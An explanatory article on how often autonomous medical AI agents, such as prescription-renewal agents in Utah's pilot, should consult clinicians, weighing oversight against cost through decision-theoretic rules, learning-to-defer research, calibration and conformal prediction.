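# How often autonomous medical agents should consult clinicians: the trade-off between oversight and efficiency

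## What does it mean for a medical agent to consult a clinician?

An autonomous medical agent is a computer program that carries out a piece of clinical work by itself. It may renew a prescription, interview a patient before an appointment, telephone someone who has just left hospital, or read a scan and file the report. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to interpret and write language. Hospitals and regulators seldom let an agent work entirely alone, so a doctor or another licensed clinician reviews or takes over some of its decisions, before or after they take effect. Each such review or takeover is a consultation. More consultations give clinicians more chances to stop an error, but they also take up clinicians' time and keep patients waiting, so someone has to decide how many there should be.

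### Advising and acting

Computers have advised doctors for decades. Older decision-support software follows fixed rules. For example, it displays a warning if two drugs on a patient's list interact, then does nothing more. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) groups what an agent adds into planning, action, reflection and memory. An agent told to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment splits the job into steps, retrieves the guideline, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for interacting drugs and recommends a monitoring programme. It can evaluate its own results along the way and store what it has gathered for later use.

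*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a medical agent more formally, as six modules (perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its own actions) working under partial observability. This means that the agent never has the patient's true condition as an input and must act on an estimate built from images, old reports and the output of other programs. This limitation is a large part of the case for consultation, because a clinician may have evidence that the agent lacks.

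*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) grades medical language models by what they are allowed to do, which is separate from what they are able to do. At L0, the model explains general concepts, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1, it reorganises information, such as by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note. At L2, it gives advice about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but it cannot operate other software or change the record, so a clinician has to turn the advice into an order by hand. At L3, it assembles the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

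An agent moves from advising to acting between L2 and L3. Bad advice at L2 has no effect until a person acts on it, but at L3 the order is already written and needs only a signature to take effect. Ye and colleagues end their scale at L3, where the agent must consult every time, though they expect later systems to carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature for each. How often to consult becomes a matter of choice just beyond L3, when an agent may send some renewals to the pharmacy by itself. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

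### One renewal, four kinds of consultation

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman asks an agent for another 90 days of her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy record shows an active prescription and regular refills, and she reports no side effects. But three weeks ago a hospital doctor stopped these tablets because her kidney function had worsened. The doctor changed several medicines at once, and she missed this change. The agent cannot access the hospital's letter.

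Cases like hers are a known weakness of renewing prescriptions from pharmacy records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on the state's trial of AI prescription renewal, points out that a discharge summary may show that a doctor has stopped a drug while the dispensing data still list the prescription as active. It adds that a full medical record can also reveal new kidney disease or a recent pregnancy.

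In **pre-issuance review**, a clinician must approve the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This can stop an error that nobody suspected before the patient receives any tablets. Whether it stops the error in this case depends on what the clinician reads. She will refuse the renewal if she sees the hospital letter, but if she sees only the agent's summary, she will lack the same information the agent lacked and will probably sign. Ordinary clinics may not review renewals thoroughly either. The Utah office describes a common arrangement in which a covering clinician approves refills from a queue with little individual review of recent tests, although it concedes that national data on the depth of such reviews are limited. Pre-issuance review also makes every patient wait for a signature, including those whose renewal was never in doubt.

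In **escalation**, the agent hands the case to a clinician, who makes the decision. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the agent in Utah must escalate cases that fall outside the guidelines, are clinically complex or involve conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. If the woman mentions her hospital stay, a well-built agent escalates and she does not get the tablets. If she doesn't mention it, the agent has no evidence of a problem and no reason to escalate, so this safeguard does not protect her.

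A small change in the facts can change the right action. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a refill request that the agent should grant when the information is complete, ask about when the dose is missing, and escalate when symptoms of an overactive thyroid appear after the request. The example illustrates the decisions an agent has to get right, but the paper's 400 test episodes are synthetic and a single author set the correct answers, so the results don't measure how often agents in clinics make mistakes.

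In **retrospective review**, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician checks it a day or a week later. The clinician cannot prevent the first dispensing but can call the patient, cancel the remaining supply and order a blood test. For a drug that causes harm slowly, stopping after four days instead of ninety may avoid most of the danger. But if the patient is severely allergic to the drug, the review might come too late to help.

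**Sampled review.** The clinician checks only a fixed share of cases after the fact, say one in ten, so there is a nine-in-ten chance that nobody ever looks at this woman's renewal. Sampling mostly protects later patients. If a month's sample turns up three renewals of drugs that hospitals had stopped, the clinic can give the agent access to discharge letters or bar it from renewing after a hospital stay. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) assigns human supervisors this work of correcting systemic errors and limiting the AI's authority, and warns against using humans only as an emergency safeguard. A clinic that relied on escalation alone would be doing that, since no clinician would ever look at the cases the agent classed as easy.

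### A hundred requests

Suppose the agent handles 100 renewal requests. It escalates 20 and decides the other 80 alone. A clinician later checks 40 of those 80, chosen at random. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What happened to the request | A clinician should have decided it | The agent could handle it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escalated it | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| The agent decided alone, and a clinician checked later | 2 | 38 | 40 |
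| The agent decided alone, and no clinician saw it | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The *consultation rate* is the share of cases that a clinician sees, which here is 20 plus 40, or 60%. It is easy to confuse with the share of cases that the agent escalates, which here is 20%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent escalated 28% of cases in the pilot's first five months. Physicians also reviewed the other 72%, so the consultation rate was 100%.

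Six of the 20 escalations were *over-cautious*, meaning that the clinician judged the agent could have handled them. That label is one person's opinion and can be wrong. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a test of an agent that triages readings from patients monitored at home, two adjudicators reviewed 17 of the agent's most extreme apparent over-escalations. The majority of the original clinician reviewers had voted "not an issue" on nine of the 17, but neither adjudicator gave that verdict on any of them. Seventeen hand-picked disagreements cannot show that escalations labeled over-cautious are usually justified, but a clinic should have someone re-read a few of the "unnecessary" cases before tuning its agent to escalate less.

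Four requests were *missed escalations*, which the agent decided alone but should have handed to a clinician. They make up 5% of the 80 decisions the agent made alone and 22% of the 18 cases that needed a clinician. Zheng and colleagues use the second figure, which is higher and more informative for a patient who needs a clinician. A real clinic could not fill in the whole table, because two of its four cells count requests that no clinician saw.

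Now suppose that all four ended in a wrong renewal. The reviewing clinician checked two of them and noticed one error. Her *catch rate*, the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects among the requests she checks, is 50%, but only one of the four wrong renewals comes to light. If she had checked the same 40 requests with the same attention before the pharmacy received them, she would have prevented that error instead of discovering it afterwards.

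The *agreement rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the clinician would also have made. Suppose she agrees with 38 of the 40, or 95%. One of her two disagreements is the error she caught. The other is a sound renewal, but she wanted a laboratory result first. Physicians in Utah, who agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, also disagreed because they wanted more information. Her 38 agreements include the error she overlooked. A high agreement rate can thus come from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer, and a clinic can't tell which from the rate alone.

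### The two sides of the trade

Clinician review is meant to stop errors before they hurt someone, or at least to end the harm sooner. But it takes time from clinicians, who are already in short supply. The Utah office notes that a new patient in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and that estimates of the share of American adults without a primary-care provider range from about 10% to 25%. An agent could in principle renew an eligible prescription for these people in minutes, but each required clinician signature adds delay.

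Running out of tablets also harms people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason people stop taking their medicines, including cost, side effects and forgetting, so it cannot show how many lives faster renewals would save. About three months into the pilot, the office acknowledged on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

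More review does not guarantee better review. Ye and colleagues warn that clinicians who sign off queued actions may ignore warnings because of alert fatigue or accept the software's proposals too readily.

### "A human in the loop"

Companies and regulators often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines the phrase as active human involvement in the AI's decision-making, with real-time feedback, and reserves "human on the loop" for supervising low-risk systems. Under definitions this broad, systems with very different amounts of oversight can claim a human in the loop. Utah's physicians see every renewal, while Polaris, an agent that telephones patients, has an overall escalation rate of 0.77%, down from 3.40% in the previous version, according to its developer's own figures in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical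 Scale* (2026).

The phrase "human in the loop" means little without three details: what share of decisions the human reviews, whether she reviews them before or after they take effect, and what she can do about one she disagrees with. A doctor who reads one prescription renewal in ten, a week late, and has no authority to cancel any of them is a human in the loop, but she barely protects a patient who takes blood-pressure tablets. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for organisations to record such details. In its radiology example, monitoring is continuous during clinical work. Radiologists may accept, reject or ignore the AI's proposals, re-examine the image or ask for a second opinion, and fixed escalation rules apply to critical findings.

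A product's public description can suggest more autonomy than the product has in use. When the Utah agent launched in January 2026, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) described it as sending prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, with humans overseeing only the early days. About three months later, according to the state's status page, a licensed practitioner still authorised every request.

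Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, found the same gap beyond Utah. Between August and December 2025 they interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install or use AI in healthcare. Nearly all of them said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one researcher rated the systems she knew "0% autonomous". The participants disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers meant planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians tended to mean a workflow automated in fixed steps. One participant would not call most products agentic because they do only one task.

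One interviewee, a professor of biomedical engineering, described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. He said it cuts the clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. By his account, the software saves this time by shortening each consultation, without reducing how often clinicians are consulted.

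The study is a preprint based on interviews, and it did not observe clinics at work. Its participants came mostly from academic centres, technology companies and research institutions, and few were front-line clinicians with little exposure to AI. The interviews also ended just before Utah's pilot began. But Zhu and colleagues, who surveyed mainly imaging agents up to June 2026, also found no system that fully reaches the top level of their own scale. At that level, an agent runs a clinical workflow from end to end and calls on a human only for exceptions.

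## When is one more consultation worth its cost?

Before an agent can call on a clinician only for exceptions, someone has to define an exception. Decision theory offers a simple test. Work out the expected loss if a clinician looks at the case and the expected loss if nobody does, and consult when looking is cheaper. For a prescription renewal, the comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
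- *h* is the harm that a wrong decision does.
- *c* is the catch rate, here the chance that the clinician notices and corrects an error.
- *k* is the cost of the review, in clinician time and in delay for the patient.
- *f* is the expected harm from a clinician overturning a correct decision: the chance that she does so, multiplied by the harm when she does.

### Deriving the rule

If nobody reviews the renewal, the expected loss is p·h.

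If a clinician reviews the agent's decision, the clinic incurs a loss of k whether or not the agent is right. The agent is wrong with probability p, and the clinician misses the error with probability 1 − c, so the expected loss from missed errors is p·(1 − c)·h. The agent is right with probability 1 − p, and review can then only do harm, which adds an expected loss of (1 − p)·f. The total expected loss is k + p·(1 − c)·h + (1 − p)·f.

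Consultation is worthwhile when this total is smaller than p·h. Subtracting p·(1 − c)·h from both sides leaves the rule:

**p·h·c > k + (1 − p)·f**

The left side is the harm the review should prevent, and the right side is the review's downsides, including the good decisions it makes worse.

The figures in this example are invented. A wrong renewal does 1,000 dollars of harm on average, and the clinician catches 80% of errors. Each review costs 10 dollars, 8 for three minutes of the clinician's time and 2 for the patient's wait. The clinician also overturns one in a hundred correct renewals, at a cost of 200 dollars each time, so f, the average cost of this mistake per correct renewal reviewed, is 2 dollars. If the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, a review prevents 16 dollars of expected harm and costs just under 12, so it is worth doing. At a 1% chance, it prevents only 8 dollars of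 expected harm and still costs about 12, so it is not.

Solving the rule for p gives an escalation threshold of (k + f) / (h·c + f), above which the agent should consult. With these prices the threshold is 1.5%, but it falls to 0.3% if the harm of an error is 5,000 dollars, as it might be for a drug that can cause serious bleeding. A clinic that applies one threshold to every drug will review too many harmless renewals or too few dangerous ones.

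The catch rate, c, matters as much as the harm because the rule multiplies the two. If the clinician reads only the agent's summary, c is close to zero for an error that the summary conceals, such as one involving a drug that a hospital had stopped. Her signature is then not worth requesting, however large the harm.

The same rule applies to retrospective review, but k is smaller because the patient doesn't wait, and h includes only the harm that the clinician can still prevent. Retrospective review may therefore be the better choice where harm builds up slowly.

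A second look may do harm, which is a reason not to set f to zero. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system began to work with an AI reader. When radiologists overrode the AI to diagnose a clot and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed in 54% of cases that the new scan showed no clot. Some of the clots may have dissolved under treatment, and patients who get a second scan are not typical, so 54% is not the share of overrides that were wrong. But if some were wrong, patients may have taken blood thinners for clots they never had, and f should include the resulting risk of bleeding.

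### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow published a simpler rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs that may decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek restate his model in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023). The program receives a penalty for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty for declining, so the best strategy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for declining.

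This is the consultation rule for a perfect clinician, who catches every error (c = 1) and never overturns a correct decision (f = 0). The rule then reduces to p·h > k. Chow counted every mistake as a loss of 1 (h = 1), which leaves p > k. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the equivalent rule for a program that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The program declines to answer when its highest probability is no more than 1 minus the cost of declining, which can vary from case to case. If the cost of declining is a fifth of the cost of a mistake, the program answers only when its highest probability is above 80%.

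*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that the penalty for declining to answer has to lie between the penalties for a correct answer and a mistake. If the penalty for declining is too high, the program does better by always answering.

With the invented prices above, Chow's rule sends a renewal to the clinician when p exceeds 1%, while the full rule does so when p exceeds 1.5%. Renewals between those two thresholds would be worth reviewing if the clinician were perfect, but they aren't worth reviewing here because she misses a fifth of the errors and sometimes changes a good decision to a bad one.

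### Who is likelier to be right?

Chow's model assigns a fixed penalty for declining to answer and doesn't model the clinician. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, adds the person who receives the case, with her own strengths and weaknesses. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They prove that the rejector makes the fewest errors if it hands over exactly the cases where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

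Their result follows from the cost rule. Let q be the chance that the decision is wrong after the clinician reviews it. She leaves an agent's error in place with probability p·(1 − c) and overturns a correct decision with probability (1 − p)·g, where g is the share of correct decisions she overturns. So q = p·(1 − c) + (1 − p)·g. If a wrong overturn does as much harm as a wrong renewal, then f = g·h, and the cost rule becomes (p − q)·h > k. When review costs nothing, this reduces to p > q, which means the clinician should take the case if she is less likely than the agent to get it wrong.

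Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra cost for asking the expert, which may vary by case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) similarly defines the cost of deferral as the expert's error times a weight, plus a fixed amount. If deferral costs the same in every case, the problem reduces to Chow's.

The cases where a clinician would most reduce the chance of error can differ from those the agent is least sure of. Suppose an agent receives two hypothetical requests. In the first, a patient has taken a drug for years and the evidence about stopping it conflicts, so the agent and a clinician each have a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. The second is a renewal that looks routine, but people in this patient's situation sometimes forget to mention a hospital stay. The agent has an 8% chance of being wrong, while a clinician who can open the hospital's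 letters has a 1% chance. An agent that defers its least certain case would send the first request, which uses clinician time without making an error less likely. Sending the second would cut the chance of an error by seven percentage points.

The second request is also harder to recognise. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to have information that the classifier lacks, and they point out that this makes it difficult to know when to defer. The agent can't read the letter, so it has to learn from past cases which kinds of request clinicians handled better than it would have.

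Their training method does this by adding "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers. Each training example holds a case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The training rewards the program for putting probability on the right answer and, if the expert was also right, on "defer". Over many examples, the program learns to put more probability on "defer" in the kinds of case that the expert usually gets right. The method therefore needs a record of both what clinicians decided and what they should have decided. A clinic will struggle to supply the right decisions for renewals that nobody followed up.

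Training the classifier and the rejector together matters when the classifier can't be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably fit neither. If it is trained with the rejector, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier can learn the smaller one properly. So an agent built to work alone may not be the best partner for a clinician, even if it scores better alone. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a general version of this point. If a model is trained on all cases and some then go to humans, a different model would do better on the rest, unless the cases sent to humans had no net effect on the training.

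### When clinician hours are fixed

Many clinics have not agreed how to weigh harm against clinicians' time, but they do know how many hours a clinician can give. Okati and colleagues solve this version of the problem, in which humans can take no more than a set share of the cases. Their solution ranks cases by how much the model's expected loss exceeds the human's, then hands over those with the largest gap first until humans reach their limit. It stops sooner if the human would not do better on any of the remaining cases, because handing those over would add errors.

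Using the cost rule's terms, the clinic ranks renewals by p·h·c − (1 − p)·f and reviews the highest-ranked first. If some reviews take much longer than others, it should divide each renewal's value by the minutes its review needs. The budget also implies a price for a review. If the clinic runs out of hours at renewals where a review would prevent 30 dollars of harm, it is acting as if a review cost 30 dollars.

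The agent must choose before anyone knows the right answer or what the clinician would decide, so Okati and colleagues train another model to predict which cases the ideal ranking would hand over. They also show that replacing the humans with one typical expert answer per case gives a biased estimate of the loss when experts disagree.

Franc and colleagues prove a related result for programs that can decline to answer. A designer may set a penalty for declining, a maximum error rate for the cases the program answers, or a minimum share of cases it must answer. All three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and decline those above a threshold. A clinic can therefore start from whichever of the three numbers it can best justify.

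A fixed amount of clinician time can also allow more than one look at a difficult case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm that read every image had one of about 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made far more errors than usual on a small set of images, and doctors could read those instead. Part of the gain came from using the effort saved on the other images to have several doctors read each remaining one. A clinic that used the agent to cut its total clinician hours would lose that part of the gain.

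As the penalty for using human time rises, the best policy eventually uses the AI alone. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests this on chest findings, using a policy that assigns each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's help. Performance is scored from 0 to 1, minus a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part. With no penalty, the policy scored about 0.025 higher than its comparison policy. At a penalty of 0.02, it kept radiologists much more often for cloudy areas in the lung than for abnormalities around the heart. At higher penalties, it used the AI alone. The penalty at which this happens depends on how much radiologists add to the AI's reading, so it will differ between clinical tasks.

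### A thousand requests

In an invented example, an agent decides 1,000 renewal requests and gets 20 wrong. A clinician takes three minutes to review a request and catches 80% of the errors in the cases she sees. The agent ranks its requests by risk, and the riskiest 200 contain 14 of the 20 errors.

| Requests reviewed | Clinician hours | Errors among them | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
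|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 200 | 10 | 14 | 11.2 | 0.9 |
| Other 800 | 40 | 6 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3.1 |

Reviewing everything catches 16 errors in 50 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 200 catches 11.2 in 10 hours, which is 70% as many errors in 20% of the time.

The clinic has to apply the rule to the next request in the queue, because the average over the whole queue could easily give the wrong answer. Across all 1,000 requests, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, which is above the 1.5% threshold from the earlier prices, and reviewing them all prevents about 4,000 dollars more harm than it costs. But the error rate is 7% among the riskiest 200 and only 0.75% among the rest. Reviewing only the riskiest 200 comes out about 8,800 dollars ahead. Reviewing the other 800 takes another 40 hours and costs about 4,800 dollars more than the harm it prevents.

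However, selective review lets 8.8 errors through, compared with 4 under full review. If an average error caused $5,000 of harm, the threshold for review would be 0.3%, and the other 800 requests would be worth reviewing as a group.

The result also depends on how well the agent ranks requests by risk. If it couldn't tell risky requests from safe ones, the 200 reviewed requests would include about 4 errors, of which clinicians would catch 3.2. The 40 hours saved would then come almost entirely from letting errors through.

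The example so far assumes that the clinician catches 80% of the errors in the requests she reads, however many she reads. If reading all 1,000 makes her less careful, full review loses some of its advantage. If her catch rate falls to 56%, full review catches 11.2 of the 20 errors, the same number as selective review at 80%. Below 56%, full review catches fewer errors than selective review, even though the clinic pays for five times as many hours.

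### How reliable are the inputs?

The derivation is sound, but a clinic has to supply every number in it. It can price three minutes of a clinician's time from her salary, but it has no equally good figure for the harm of a month on the wrong blood-pressure tablets. Franc and colleagues note that the penalty for declining is hard to define when it is in different units from the penalty for a mistake. In the thousand-request example, raising the assumed harm of an error from $1,000 to $5,000 reverses the decision on 800 patients, and reasonable people could defend either figure. Setting a budget avoids having to price an error, but someone still has to justify giving the clinician ten hours rather than twenty.

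Raghu and colleagues consider a related dispute, about whether a machine's error should count for more than a human's. They multiply every machine error by a weight. On roughly 40% of the retinal images the algorithm made no errors, so even a heavy weight would not change the result for those images. This is a good argument for automating easy cases even where the public is much less forgiving of machines. However, an algorithm with no errors in a test set may still make a few in a clinic, and a heavy weight would magnify them, which weakens the argument.

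The chance of error, p, is even harder to estimate. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known beforehand, as Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In a clinic, that might mean one for each group of drugs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* goes further and calls Chow's rule inappropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data, as every medical agent must.

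The agent's probability estimates don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If an 80% chance of being right is enough for the agent to answer alone, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. If the number of consultations is fixed, the agent only has to rank the cases correctly. But the error threshold in medicine can be very low, and it takes a great many cases to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%.

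Neither defence helps with a new kind of case. Suppose the agent starts renewing a drug it has never handled, and it reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 97% of the time. The true p is 3%, twice the threshold, but the agent applies the rule using its own estimate of 0.5%, so it sends none of these renewals for review. The sensible default is to treat p as high until clinicians have reviewed enough cases to build up a record. The cost rule alone wouldn't lead to those reviews, because it counts only the benefit to the patient whose case is reviewed and leaves out what the clinic learns for later cases.

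The clinic's choice of how often to consult can also change the catch rate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that most earlier work treats the human expert as equally accurate all day. In their model, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as cases pile up. Only the cases that the AI hands over add to the pile, so each handover affects the expert's accuracy on the next. Their system tracks the expert's workload and sets upper and lower limits on how many cases she receives. On slides of colon tissue, its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and the expert, was about 84.1%, compared with 83.2% for the best older method. The gain is small and the experts were simulated. The system also beat the alternatives when tested with a decline taken from an older study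 of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular fatigue curve. If an expert's accuracy changes over time, the best rule for when to consult her changes too, and a case that should go to her in the morning may be better left to the AI by late afternoon. They tested this on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Taking the time of day into account raised the average score from 0.792 to 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so we can't infer much about the size of the gain in a real department. Fatigue in their simulation also depends only on the time of day, so sending the radiologist fewer cases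 doesn't reduce it.

When a clinician is tired, both systems give the AI more decisions. This is the right response only if the AI's error rate is well known. Mou and colleagues warn that the shift can weaken oversight when the AI is making the mistakes, and they want experts to keep the power to override it. They also note that a system that rarely defers can't detect that the expert has recovered, and suggest that it defer occasionally to check. A clinic could also give the queue to a colleague who has just started her shift, an option that neither model includes.

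If the catch rate falls as reviews increase, each extra consultation makes the clinician slightly worse at all the others, an effect the basic rule leaves out. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, this effect can be calculated by assuming that the catch rate drops by three percentage points for every 100 reviews beyond the first 200, and that the riskiest 400 requests hold 17 of the 20 errors. Reviewing those 400 at a catch rate of 74% finds 12.6 errors, compared with 11.2 from reviewing 200. Reviewing all 1,000 at 56% finds 11.2 again. The last 600 reviews take 30 hours and reduce the number of errors caught, because they add only three errors to the queue and make the clinician worse at finding the other 17.

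## How does an agent choose which cases to send to a clinician?

The saving in the thousand-request example depended on the agent picking out its riskiest 200 cases. A real agent has to do this using only the request, the records it can open and its own output. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare this kind of oversight to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student appears at the office. Their article is an opinion piece, but escalation does depend on the agent recognising its own limits.

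### Fixed rules

The simplest method is a list of triggers that clinicians write in advance. The agent escalates if the drug is on a high-risk list, if the patient reports a red-flag symptom such as chest pain, or if two records contradict each other. A clinician can read the list and predict which cases the agent will escalate.

Atman Health (2026), which is building an agent for heart failure, relies heavily on rules. Doctors treat heart failure with four classes of drug, adding them and raising the doses over months while checking kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure. In Atman's agent, a language model reads the records and talks to patients, while a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions using more than 9,000 explicit criteria. The engine checks for reasons to avoid a drug before proposing it. The company's chief medical officer argues that one wrong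 adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department, so a physician must be able to ask what the system checked and whether it gives the same answer every time. These details come from a company press release, which reports no test results.

Rules can still fail when the facts they receive are wrong or incomplete. If the language model misreads a potassium level of 5.8 as 3.8, the engine will apply a sound rule to the wrong number. A rule about conflicting records wouldn't have helped the woman whose hospital had stopped her blood-pressure tablets, because the agent could open only one of the two records. Rules also miss combinations that nobody thought to write down. A clinic can add broader rules to cover these, but a rule that escalates every patient over 75 will also send the clinician many healthy patients.

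### Confidence thresholds and calibration

An agent can also escalate whenever its confidence falls below a set level. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general model of an agent that reviews the outcome of its actions and schedules human confirmation when its confidence drops. For a prescription, the check has to come before the agent sends it to the pharmacy.

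The threshold works as intended only if the agent's confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. If an agent reports 98% confidence in each of 1,000 renewals, the clinic expects 20 errors. If the agent is right in only 950 of them, there are 50 errors.

Besides being well calibrated, an agent has to report lower confidence on the cases it gets wrong. An agent that reports 98% confidence for every prescription renewal and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures give the clinic no way to find the 2% it gets wrong.

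Language models make both tasks difficult. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which measures how predictable the wording was. If a model writes a ten-token finding, it might give nine tokens a probability of 99% but give only 50% to the token that decides between "clot" and "no clot". The score is (0.99⁹ × 0.5)^(1/10), or about 92%. If the finding has fifty tokens and the other forty-nine each get 99%, the score rises to about 98%, although the diagnosis is no more certain.

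A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the model generates that number as text, and it need not match how often the model is right. Training can also make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before the final stage of training, which makes a model more helpful and better behaved, but matched it much less well afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a clinic should measure the calibration of the model it uses. Goodman and Morgan think that clinical agents will probably have to be less confident and more cautious, and they worry that companies have little incentive to build them that way.

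A clinic can partly correct the agent's confidence scores by comparing them with past results. If renewals scored at 98% were right 95% of the time, the clinic can relabel 98% as 95%. Relabeling keeps the cases in the same order, so it won't help if the agent is most confident about the wrong ones.

### CoDoC

CoDoC, which researchers at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early medical test of learning to defer. It used past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician had done better at each level of the AI's confidence score, rather than assuming the score was reliable. It then sent each new case to whichever had the better record at that level. For each past case, it needed only the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, not the scans or access to the AI's inner workings.

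On British breast-screening data, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual system of two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers. In triaging chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems the researchers tried.

Those results came from past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them. A radiologist who sees a third as many scans, most of them difficult, might become more careful or more tired. Later research has begun to model these effects, including the two 2026 systems that adjust for an expert's fatigue. Work on language-model agents has mostly taken a different approach. The two agent systems described below use the AI's own signals to decide when to call a clinician,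 without estimating whether the clinician would do better on the case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It guarantees the set contains the right answer at a rate the clinic chooses, such as 95%. The agent can send a case to a clinician whenever the set contains more than one answer.

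Suppose the only possible answers are "renew" and "refuse", and the clinic has 999 past requests for which it knows the right one. It ranks these requests by the probability the agent gave to the right answer, from highest to lowest. For 95% coverage, it takes the 950th value, which in this invented example is 30%. For each new request, every answer to which the agent gives at least 30% goes into the set. If the agent gives 92% to "renew" and 8% to "refuse", the set contains only "renew", and the agent acts. If the split is 65% to 35%, the set contains both answers, and the agent escalates.

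The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. An overconfident agent will have given some right answers a very low probability in the past, which lowers the cut-off and puts more requests into the two-answer group. But new requests must be statistically interchangeable with the old ones. If the agent starts handling renewals for a new drug, the guarantee no longer holds.

The 95% also applies to all requests together, while the clinic cares most about the ones that no clinician sees. Suppose 200 of the next 1,000 requests produce a set with both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, because they contain both possible answers. If the agent's sets miss the right answer for 50 of the 1,000 requests, all 50 misses fall among the 800 it decides alone, so its error rate on those is 6.25% rather than 5%.

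Even when overall coverage is 95%, it can also be much lower for one group of patients. For example, coverage could be 97% for the nine-tenths of patients on common drugs and 77% for the remaining tenth on blood thinners. A clinic can set a separate cut-off for each group of drugs, but it then needs enough past cases in each. Like learning to defer, the method needs correct labels for the past cases. It also needs a fixed list of answers, so it is poorly suited to an agent that writes a free-text patient history.

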